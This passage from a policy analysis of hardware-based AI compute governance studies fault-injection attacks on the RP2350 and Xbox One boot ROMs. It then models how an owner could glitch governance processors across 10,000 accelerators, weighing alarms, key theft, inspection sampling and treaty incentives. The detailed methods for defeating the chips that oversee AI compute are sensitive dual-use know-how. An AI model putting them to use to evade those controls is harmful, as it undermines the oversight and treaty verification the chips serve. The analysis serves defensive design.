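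Besides its glitch detectors, the chip has a circuit called a redundancy coprocessor. According to Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025), the program calls this circuit to check that code runs in the right order, that functions return correctly, and that important values are valid. If a check fails, the coprocessor halts every core. The boot ROM uses it extensively.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that contestants could read the boot ROM's code, which Raspberry Pi had published, and that the challenge came with a test board that made the power and clock lines easier to reach. Raspberry Pi received four valid entries by the deadline and paid the full prize for each. Hextree, Roth's company, found a fifth attack during a review that Raspberry Pi had commissioned.

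| Attacker | Method | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage disturbance of the fuse memory | A power failure during a sensitive read will also spoil a known value read next to it |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Once hardened code has checked a request, the code it calls can trust the request |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | The chip runs the same data whose signature it checked |
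| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Nobody can reliably cause two well-timed faults |
| IOActive | Readout with an ion beam | Nobody can read antifuses by examining the silicon |

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains the five attacks. Cullen's attack targeted the antifuses that store the chip's security settings and keys. When the chip starts, a circuit reads the settings along with a known "guard" value, which should read incorrectly if the power fails. But when the power drops, this memory can keep returning the last value read from it. Cullen used this to make the chip read the guard value in place of its settings. Interpreted as settings, that value happened to open the debug port and start the chip's RISC-V cores, which lack the Arm cores' protections.

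The problem was the combination of the memory's behaviour and that particular guard value. Raspberry Pi doesn't regard the memory's behaviour as a flaw in itself. A designer who tested the memory and the guard check separately could easily have missed the problem.

Muench attacked a restart function in the boot ROM. One kind of restart jumps to any address the caller chooses, without a signature check, so only signed firmware may request it. The code that receives restart commands over USB had protection against faults, but the function that carried them out was written as if its inputs were already safe. Skipping either of two instructions in that function turned an ordinary restart into the kind that skips the signature check. Raspberry Pi partly blames the order in which the compiler arranged the instructions.

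The glitch detectors also worked less well in the boot ROM's USB code. Muench, Cullen and colleagues explain in their *Security through Transparency* slides that the detectors were calibrated for the chip's full speed, while the USB code runs from a slower clock. A designer who slows a governance processor's clock to give signals more time to settle must also recalibrate its detectors.

Courdesses aimed a laser at the chip after it had loaded an unsigned image but before it hashed that image. One fault made the chip instead hash a genuine signed image that he had supplied. The signature check correctly accepted the genuine image, and the chip then ran the unsigned one. The laser affected too small an area to trigger the detectors. Courdesses had built the laser system himself on a limited budget.

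Hextree's electromagnetic pulses also did not trigger the detectors, which measure only at particular places on the chip. The boot ROM locks parts of the fuse memory before it allows communication over USB. The locking code calculated each setting twice, compared the results, and read the setting back after writing it. Two faults could still leave those parts unlocked, and Raspberry Pi describes the double fault as reasonably reliable.

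IOActive opened the chip and used a focused ion beam, an instrument for analysing defective chips, to make the bits in its antifuse memory visible. The attack involved no fault injection, so redundant checks and glitch detectors can't prevent it. It revealed whether at least one of two neighbouring bits was set, but not which one. IOActive believes that further work could separate the bits and that the technique would work on other antifuse memories, though it hadn't tested any. If a governance processor kept its attestation key in antifuse memory, an owner might copy the key without running the chip.

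*USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cullen's attack and the laser attack required irreversible physical changes to the chip. Muench's voltage attack and Hextree's electromagnetic attack did not, so an inspector might find no trace of either.

### What Raspberry Pi changed

After the challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detection worked, how hard it is to inject several faults when their timing is uncertain, and the cost and complexity of laser attacks. Many fault models exclude double faults because they are hard to inject, or lasers because they are expensive and complex to use. Raspberry Pi misjudged these factors even though it had paid for outside testing before launch.

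In November 2025, Raspberry Pi also withdrew its earlier advice on random delays and recommended against using them. The coprocessor can add a random pause to each instruction, but Hextree found that an attacker could measure the pauses through side channels, which are signals, such as power use, that reveal what a chip is doing. In practice, the pauses can make a glitch easier to time. A designer who wants random delays in a governance processor should therefore test whether an attacker can detect them from outside the chip.

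In mid-2025 Raspberry Pi began selling a new revision of the chip, A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists the fixes. A new boot ROM removes the weaknesses that Muench, Courdesses and Hextree exploited and adds further defences. Changes to the circuit around the fuse memory address Cullen's attack. Raspberry Pi made all these changes in the chip's wiring layers alone, which is much cheaper than a complete redesign. Some of the fixes had already appeared in an intermediate revision, A3, and Raspberry Pi put about 30,000 A3 chips on its own boards.

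Owners of the original revision, A2, can block Muench's attack by disabling the dangerous restart mode. They can block Hextree's by disabling the USB loader, but then they can no longer update the chip over USB. When Raspberry Pi announced the results, it had no remedy for the laser attack or Cullen's attack on these chips. It later withdrew its remaining stock of A2, but it had already sold more than half a million boards since the launch. If these were governance processors, their owners would have a reason to keep the old chips.

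The ion-beam readout still works on A4. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each secret bit together with its opposite, so that every pair looks the same. It also recommends giving each device its own keys, so that reading one chip doesn't expose the rest. The pairing would fail if attackers learned to read neighbouring bits separately.

Raspberry Pi warns that the detectors can't catch every glitch, especially at low clock speeds. They are off by default, and the company recommends enabling them through the fuses so they are active before any software runs.

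There is less public evidence about how well A4 resists faults, because the second challenge offers $20,000 for recovering an encryption key from the chip's power use rather than for glitching it. Nobody had won by early 2026, when Raspberry Pi removed one of the defences to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026).

### The Xbox One

The Xbox One, released in 2013, has a threat model much like a governance processor's. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains that Microsoft treated the owner as the threat because owners of earlier consoles had modified them to run pirated games.

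Chen (2019) explains in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that Microsoft and AMD built a custom chip for the console and treated everything it read from flash memory, the hard drive and even main memory as untrustworthy. A small security processor inside the chip starts first, from its own boot ROM, and checks the software that follows. The other layers are protected separately and change their keys with updates, so breaking one version doesn't help with the next, but the boot ROM has no such fallback.

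Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes the boot ROM's protections:

- It contains only about 19 kilobytes of code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily.
- It requires two kinds of digital signature.
- A memory protection unit limits which parts of memory the running code may use.
- Error-correcting codes protect the instructions that the processor fetches.
- It inserts random delays.
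- The usual debugging interfaces are disabled.

Microsoft expected the Xbox One's boot ROM to withstand several targeted glitches by a persistent attacker, according to the abstract of the RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Nobody publicly defeated the boot ROM for about 12 years. Then, in that talk in March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that used two voltage glitches in one start-up.

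The first glitch made the processor skip the code that sets up the memory protection unit, so later code ran without the unit's restrictions. The second glitch struck while the boot ROM was copying data that the owner controls. It corrupted the program counter, so the processor jumped into that data and executed it as code. This happened before any signature check, so requiring two signatures gave no more protection than requiring one.

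The attack succeeded although Microsoft had hidden most signs of what the boot ROM was doing. Gaasedelen reconstructed the boot ROM's progress from the chip's power use and the signals the chip exchanged with other components. These gave him reliable reference points for timing his glitches despite the random delays.

Semiconductor Engineering reports that each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one start-up in 10,000:

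> 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If a start-up took three seconds, an attack that needed one such glitch would take five minutes on average, while this one, which needs two, would take a little over eight hours. Requiring a second fault made the attack 100 times slower, but that is not enough against an owner who can leave the equipment running overnight.

Finding the right settings was much slower and took millions of start-ups. *Xbox One впервые взломали*, an article on the Russian technology site iGuides, gives a success rate of about one in a million start-ups but doesn't explain the figure, which may include attempts made while finding the settings. All these numbers come from press reports of the talk, so they are less certain than the rates published for AMD's server chips.

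The attack gives the owner control of the console at every level, and Microsoft can't repair the boot ROM with an update. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reports that it works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and One X. iGuides says the later models check the start-up process twice. That would explain why this attack fails on them, but nobody has shown that they would resist an attack designed for them.

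The Xbox One's 12 years of resistance would be an excellent result for an accelerator that may be useful for only five or six years. But somebody may have broken the console earlier and kept quiet. The people who attack consoles also have far fewer resources than a state that wants to evade a treaty. The Xbox One is therefore evidence that careful design can keep hobbyists out for a long time, but weaker evidence about how long it would delay a well-funded team.

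### What a proof would have covered

Nobody seems to have published a formal proof about the boot ROM of either the RP2350 or the Xbox One, so the attacks on them are not evidence that verified code withstands glitches better or worse than unverified code. An ordinary correctness proof would not have ruled out these attacks, because it is based on the assumption that the faults they involve do not occur.

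Muench's attack is the most instructive for people who write verified firmware. The restart function relied on its caller to check the request. In SPARK, developers would write this assumption as a precondition. Once the tool had proved that every caller satisfies it, they could leave out a second check, just as they can leave out Ada's run-time checks, which would create the same weakness.

Muench needed to skip only one instruction, so an attempt to prove the compiled boot ROM secure against a single skip should have failed at the restart function and revealed the weakness. Hextree's attack and the Xbox attack each needed two faults, so the vulnerable routines in both boot ROMs could have been proven secure against one fault (k = 1) and still been open to these attacks.

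Neither kind of software proof would probably have revealed Cullen's attack. The chip misread its settings before the boot ROM started, and software proofs normally assume those settings are correct. A proof that covered the attack would have to include wrong settings among its starting states, but software can't protect a chip that has already opened its debug port and started a different core. Only a test or proof of the fuse circuit could have found the problem. None of these proofs would cover IOActive's readout, because the attacker doesn't need the program to run.

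### Open and secret designs

Researchers broke the RP2350, whose boot ROM code was public, within about five months of its launch, but took 12 years to break the Xbox One, whose code was secret. It is unclear how much secrecy contributed to this difference, because Raspberry Pi was also paying people to attack its chip, which was cheap and general-purpose, while Microsoft's was a custom design.

Secrecy almost certainly slowed Gaasedelen down, because he had to infer what the Xbox was doing from faint outside signals. However, secrecy protects a boot ROM only until somebody reads it, as attackers did on the Tegra X2 and the MediaTek phone chip. One copy reveals the boot code of every chip of the same model.

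An open design also lets honest reviewers look for the same weaknesses. Tollec and colleagues could find and repair the flaw in OpenTitan's register file because the circuit was public. In their talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, stacksmashing and nsr, two of the RP2350's attackers, credit Raspberry Pi with working with researchers to improve the next revision, which came out about a year after the launch. By contrast, any outsider who found a flaw in the original Xbox One after 2013 was too late to protect the consoles Microsoft had already sold.

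A reader of Raspberry Pi's announcement objected that the company was publicising exploits. Eben Upton, its chief executive, agreed that this was a drawback and said the best policy might change as the number of vulnerable devices grew. But he argued that pretending to customers that all is well doesn't work when attackers already know the exploits. His concession matters for AI chips because publishing a new attack when a million accelerators are already in use helps every owner who wants to evade the rules, even if it also lets the maker fix the next generation.

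A governance processor's design may have to be public, because the flexHEG proposals call for open designs that rival states can check. If owners will see the design anyway, it makes sense to publish it early and invite attacks on prototype chips, while a change to the wiring layers can still be included in every chip sold.

An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a chip is secure, as the RP2350's first month showed. Someone who could use a glitch to evade controls on a large cluster might gain far more than $20,000 by keeping it secret, and a state's laboratory would probably not enter. A prize is a useful addition to a commissioned test. Commissioned testers are paid whether or not they succeed, so they can spend months on attacks that may lead nowhere.

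### Tests of governance processors

There appears to be no published fault-injection test of a governance-processor prototype. The closest evidence comes from tests of other security processors, such as AMD's, Intel's and the OpenTitan design, but none of those tests checked whether a fault could leave an AI accelerator running without supervision.

Like AMD, Microchip offers little help against a chip's owner. Microchip's *SAMA5D44 Fault Injection Vulnerability* (2026) discloses that voltage glitches can defeat the boot protections of one of its processors, and the company mainly recommends preventing physical access to the power supply.

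A useful test would therefore cover the complete board, including the accelerator, its power supply and its cooling. The testers should have the source code and some chips on which they can run their own programs, as a determined owner might. They should try voltage, electromagnetic and laser attacks, including two faults in one start-up, and test the detectors at the boot ROM's clock speed. They should count an attack as successful if it results in forbidden work or a false report, or if the accelerator keeps running after the processor has crashed.

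The test also needs enough time. Muench says his attack on the RP2350 took several months and involved many dead ends, even though he had the boot ROM's code. A laboratory that allowed only a few weeks could easily have missed it.

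## Estimating the cost of attacking many chips

Glitching one governance processor compromises one chip, but a rule about large training runs covers thousands. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design meant to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. Whether a successful glitch threatens a rule on that scale depends on how much of the work the owner has to repeat for each additional chip.

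### Three outcomes of an attack

If the owner glitches secure boot to run his own firmware but loses control at the next reset, he has to attack each chip again every time it restarts.

Some attacks make a lasting change to one chip, such as setting back a stored usage counter or permanently opening the debug port. The change survives a reset, so the attacker has to attack each chip only once.

A stolen key or piece of decrypted firmware may work for many chips. If it does, the owner needs only one successful attack, because copying the secret costs nothing.

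Designers can partly control which outcome an attacker gets. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block performs an essential function, such as routing data, and stops when its usage allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and the block adds to it only after receiving a licence signed for a random number it has just generated. A fault that raises the allowance therefore works only until the chip powers off, and the owner can't reuse an old licence. The blocks check licences with a public key, so they hold no valuable secret for an attacker to steal.

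Four common controls affect the outcomes differently:

| Control | Fault at every start | Lasting change to one chip | Stolen secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys unique to each chip | Don't prevent the fault | Don't prevent the change | Limit the thief to posing as one chip, if inspectors check which chip a key belongs to |
| Key revocation | Cuts off a chip that needs to communicate with honest devices | The same | Stops the forgeries once somebody notices the theft |
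| Repeated attestation | Forces a new attack if each report requires a restart | Helps if the change shows up in the report | Doesn't help, because the thief can sign every report |
| Inspection | Can find glitching equipment | Can find altered chips or settings | Can find chips that nobody has reported |

Giving each chip a unique key did little to protect AMD's customers, because they would accept a report from any genuine AMD chip. Inspectors need a register that links each key to one accelerator, its owner and its location, so that somebody would notice if ten thousand hidden accelerators all reported under one stolen identity.

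*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to licences. Each licence names one device and carries a number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so the owner can't copy a licence to another chip or use it twice.

Revocation works only after somebody discovers the theft and tells the other devices. The quarterly updates that Petrie and colleagues suggest could carry a list of revoked keys. A thief could then fool an honest device for up to three months after the discovery.

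Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they take samples. If they examine a fraction s of all chips, and recognise a compromised chip with probability d, the chance that they catch at least one of n compromised chips is

> 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in 1,000 newly made devices and calculate a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 are compromised. This assumes that the test always recognises a compromised device. With 10,000 compromised chips, testing at the same rate would almost certainly catch one. But a voltage glitch may leave no mark. If inspectors recognised only one glitched chip in 100, their chance of catching any of the 10,000 would fall to about 10%.

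### Secrets that affect other chips

Even a key that belongs to one chip can be used on another. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who reads a chip's private key and loads it onto a second chip in another place. The second chip can then answer location checks as if it were the first, while the first runs somewhere forbidden.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator encrypt all the data it sends to other accelerators with a single key, shared with every recipient. An owner who compromises one recipient could therefore read or forge messages from every device that sends data to it. They suggest that senders occasionally use a private key, which recipients don't have, to sign a summary of what they have sent. This would expose forged messages but wouldn't stop the owner from reading genuine ones.

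Some proposals limit the size of a cluster by allowing fast connections only within a fixed group, or pod, of accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an owner who compromises the component that decides membership could add unauthorised chips to the pod. Compromising that component could cost much less than compromising every chip.

The private key that signs licences would be the most valuable secret, because its holder could license every chip. It can be kept off the chips, so that glitching them can't reveal it. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key could license only one batch.

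### A worked example with 10,000 chips

There is no published success rate for glitching a governance processor, so this example uses assumed numbers.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds, p | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Time per attempt | 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Chips to attack | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Attack rigs | 100 | Assumed |
| Average time per chip | 28 hours | Calculated |
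| Time for all the chips | 116 days | Calculated |

The average time per chip is 10 seconds divided by p, or 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). About 5% of chips would take more than 83 hours, but over 10,000 chips these differences nearly cancel out. We assume that connecting and disconnecting each chip takes an hour of skilled work, so 10,000 chips would need 10,000 hours of it, or between five and six person-years.

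If the attack makes a lasting change, the owner has unlocked all his chips after 116 days. If he has to repeat the fault at every start, the 100 rigs unlock about 86 chips a day, and each stays unlocked only until it restarts. If we assume four weeks between restarts, about 2,400 chips would be running unlocked at any time. If the hardware forced a restart every day, only about 86 would be.

The owner could instead leave a rig attached to every chip. The equipment used against AMD's server chips cost $42, so 10,000 rigs would cost $420,000 at that price. Each chip would be available 96% of the time with restarts every four weeks, but only 46% with daily restarts. Frequent forced restarts are therefore a useful defence if the owner's firmware can't switch them off.

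Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a state's physical attacks wouldn't scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. He is describing attacks that use ion beams and microscopic probes. Glitching is easier to automate, and in this example a few staff with 100 rigs unlock 10,000 chips in four months.

An enclosure could make glitching much more like the work Ansari describes. Nobody knows how much labour opening one would take for an accelerator, or how often it would ruin the chip. If we assume 20 hours of skilled labour and one ruined chip in five, opening 10,000 would take about 111 person-years and destroy 2,000 accelerators.

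### An alarm that disables the chip

So far, failed attempts have cost the owner only time. Now suppose that a glitch detector permanently disables the chip at the first alarm. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, sets off the alarm with probability q, or does neither, in which case the owner tries again. If S is his chance of succeeding before the first alarm, then

> S = p + (1 − p − q) × S
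>
> S = p/(p + q)

With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5 (assumed), S is about 1 in 5,000. A chip lasts about two attempts on average. An owner who attacked all 10,000 chips would finish in just over half an hour, with about two chips unlocked and the rest dead.

No detector is free of false alarms, so a designer may want to disable the chip only at the m-th alarm. The owner's chance then becomes

> 1 − (q/(p + q))ᵐ

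For m = 100, this is about 2%. The table shows what each limit costs an honest owner for 10,000 chips, assuming that false alarms occur at random at a rate of one per chip every ten years and that each accelerator costs $30,000.

| Alarm that disables the chip | Attacker's chance per chip | Chips he unlocks | Chips an honest owner loses in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02% | 2 | About 3,900 |
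| Third | 0.06% | 6 | About 140 |
| Fifth | 0.10% | 10 | About 2 |
| 100th | 2.0% | 198 | Practically none |

Disabling chips at the first alarm would cost the honest owner about $118 million over five years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% increase in cost would typically count as a significant burden, with that threshold rising to 5% if regulation required the protection and 20% with strong support from the top. Losing 39% of the chips exceeds all three thresholds. A limit of five alarms almost eliminates the loss and still leaves the attacker with only ten chips, so there is little reason to allow 100 alarms.

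The false alarms may not be random, though. One power disturbance could set off the detectors in a whole rack, and a worn power supply could do so repeatedly. The designer could count simultaneous alarms on many chips as one event, but an attacker might then imitate such an event to get extra attempts.

The limit on alarms matters even more if a single success reveals a secret that works for every chip. If the first alarm disables a chip, the attacker expects to lose about 5,000 chips, worth $150 million. With a limit of five alarms, he expects to lose about 1,000 chips, worth $30 million. With a limit of 100, he expects to lose about 50, worth $1.5 million, which a billion-dollar project could easily afford.

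Petrie proposes that the glitch detectors reset a block's usage allowance instead of destroying the chip. After a false alarm, an honest owner then needs only a new licence. But the attacker starts with an allowance of zero, so on a chip with a single licence check, he loses nothing in a reset and can keep trying indefinitely.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation treats p and q as fixed, although the attacker can change both. When alarms can disable the chip, his best glitch is the one with the highest ratio of p to q, even if it succeeds less often per attempt. If a glitch has half the success rate (p = 0.00005) but sets off the alarm only once in 100 attempts, his chance of succeeding before the first alarm rises from 0.02% to 0.5%. If the detector can't sense the glitch at all, as with the laser attack on the RP2350, q is zero and he eventually succeeds on every chip.

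An attacker can practice on spare chips to find the best moment for the pulse, a choice that made a 32-fold difference on AMD's Ryzen chip. If practice raises p tenfold to 0.001, the owner in the example unlocks 10,000 chips in under 12 days instead of 116. With an alarm limit of 100, his chance of unlocking each chip rises from 2% to 18%.

Disabling chips also makes practice expensive. Researchers made nearly 487,000 attempts on AMD's Zen 3 system, most of them while searching for the right settings. With q = 0.5 and a limit of 100 alarms, each chip allows about 200 attempts, so that many attempts would use up more than 2,400 chips. With a limit of five alarms, they would use up nearly 49,000.

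The owner can avoid this cost by getting development samples with the alarms turned off, or by buying another product that uses the same processor without alarms. A manufacturer should therefore track unprotected samples and give them only to trusted testers.

Attempts aren't always independent. Successes against AMD's server chips came in uneven bursts, and chips of the same model differ slightly. Suppose that p is ten times lower on one chip in ten. Those 1,000 chips then take longer to attack than the other 9,000 together, and the total rises from 116 days to 220. This protects the defender less than it seems to, because an owner who needs only 9,000 chips can give up on the resistant ones. Testing a few samples could also mislead the designer if those samples are unusually resistant.

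**One disturbance that defeats two checks.** Suppose an attacker has to defeat two checks and has a 1% chance against each, as in the press reports on the Xbox One. If the two are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, which is the value of p in the example. But one glitch can disturb two instructions in the pipeline. If a glitch that defeats one check also defeats the other half the time, the chance is

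> 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

Attacking one chip then takes 33 minutes on average, and attacking 10,000 chips with 100 rigs takes a little over two days. The second check makes the attack twice as hard instead of 100 times as hard.

Petrie's design relies heavily on this kind of independence. He argues, without reporting any measurements, that glitches against a single mechanism are usually unreliable and that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of physically separate circuits. But a voltage dip can reach all of those circuits at once, and the attacker doesn't have to defeat them all with the same dip.

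Suppose a chip has 10,000 locked blocks, each dip unlocks 1% of those still locked, and unlocked blocks stay unlocked. About 3,660 blocks remain locked after 100 dips, and fewer than one remains locked after about 920. At ten seconds per dip, 920 dips take about two and a half hours.

Petrie suggests varying the timing of the checks from block to block, which would lower the share of locked blocks that each dip unlocks below 1%. His glitch detectors would help more here than on a chip with a single check, because they would relock blocks the attacker had already unlocked. Even at 1%, if each dip also triggers the detector in half of the unlocked blocks, the unlocked share levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, and the chip stays unusable. However, Petrie allows only about 40,000 transistors per block, which Ansari thinks is tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against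 side channels.

### What the owner gains in each governance use

The owner's gain and his risk of detection depend on how a government or treaty uses the hardware.

| Use | What the owner gains | What detection costs him | What the designer most needs to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A commercial advantage over companies that follow the rules | Penalties, and probably the advantage too | How many dead or missing chips he could explain |
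| Treaty verification | A secret lead over a rival state | The rival abandons the treaty as well | How many chips he could unlock before anyone noticed |
| Treaty enforcement | Free use of his chips after leaving the treaty | Little, if he has already left openly | How many days and chips it takes to unlock the fleet |

A company under domestic regulation would struggle to hide the attack in the example. The attack takes about 10,000 attempts per chip, and if every attempt requires a restart, a log of power-ups would reveal them. Aarne and Petrie propose such logs and would have owners explain any time a chip spent switched off. The log has to be stored where the owner's firmware can't alter it after a successful glitch.

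Aarne and Petrie also propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. A company could perhaps explain a few missing chips, but not thousands that had disabled themselves after several alarms. Keeping employees quiet would be less of an obstacle than it may seem. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of people were involved in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

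In **treaty verification**, the state's gain depends on how long it can cheat unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Let G be the value of winning an unrestricted AI race, D the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both, and W the chance that the state that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

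> G × (1 − D) × W < 1

With their example values, G = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the cheating state would need at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation (G = 2), 56% is enough. Aarne and Petrie assume that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. They admit that this is unrealistic and may make cheating look less tempting than it is.

They expect quick detection to keep W close to 50%, and a slow attack helps. If inspectors discover the attack in the example after 30 days, the state will have unlocked about 2,600 chips. With a stolen secret that worked on every chip, it could have used all 10,000 from the first day.

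**Treaty enforcement** leaves less room for failure because if one state finds a way around the rules, its rivals' chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect W to be higher. They hope that having to tamper with chips one by one would keep such a violation gradual, but they can't rule out a firmware flaw that would unlock many chips quickly.

Ansari would judge governance hardware by whether tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, but a state that has openly left a treaty can turn inspectors away, refuse updates and ignore revoked keys. It can also buy more rigs. With 1,000 rigs, it would unlock the 10,000 chips in the example in less than 12 days. More rigs wouldn't help against chips that disable themselves at the fifth alarm. The state would still end up with about ten working accelerators unless it found a glitch that the detectors missed.
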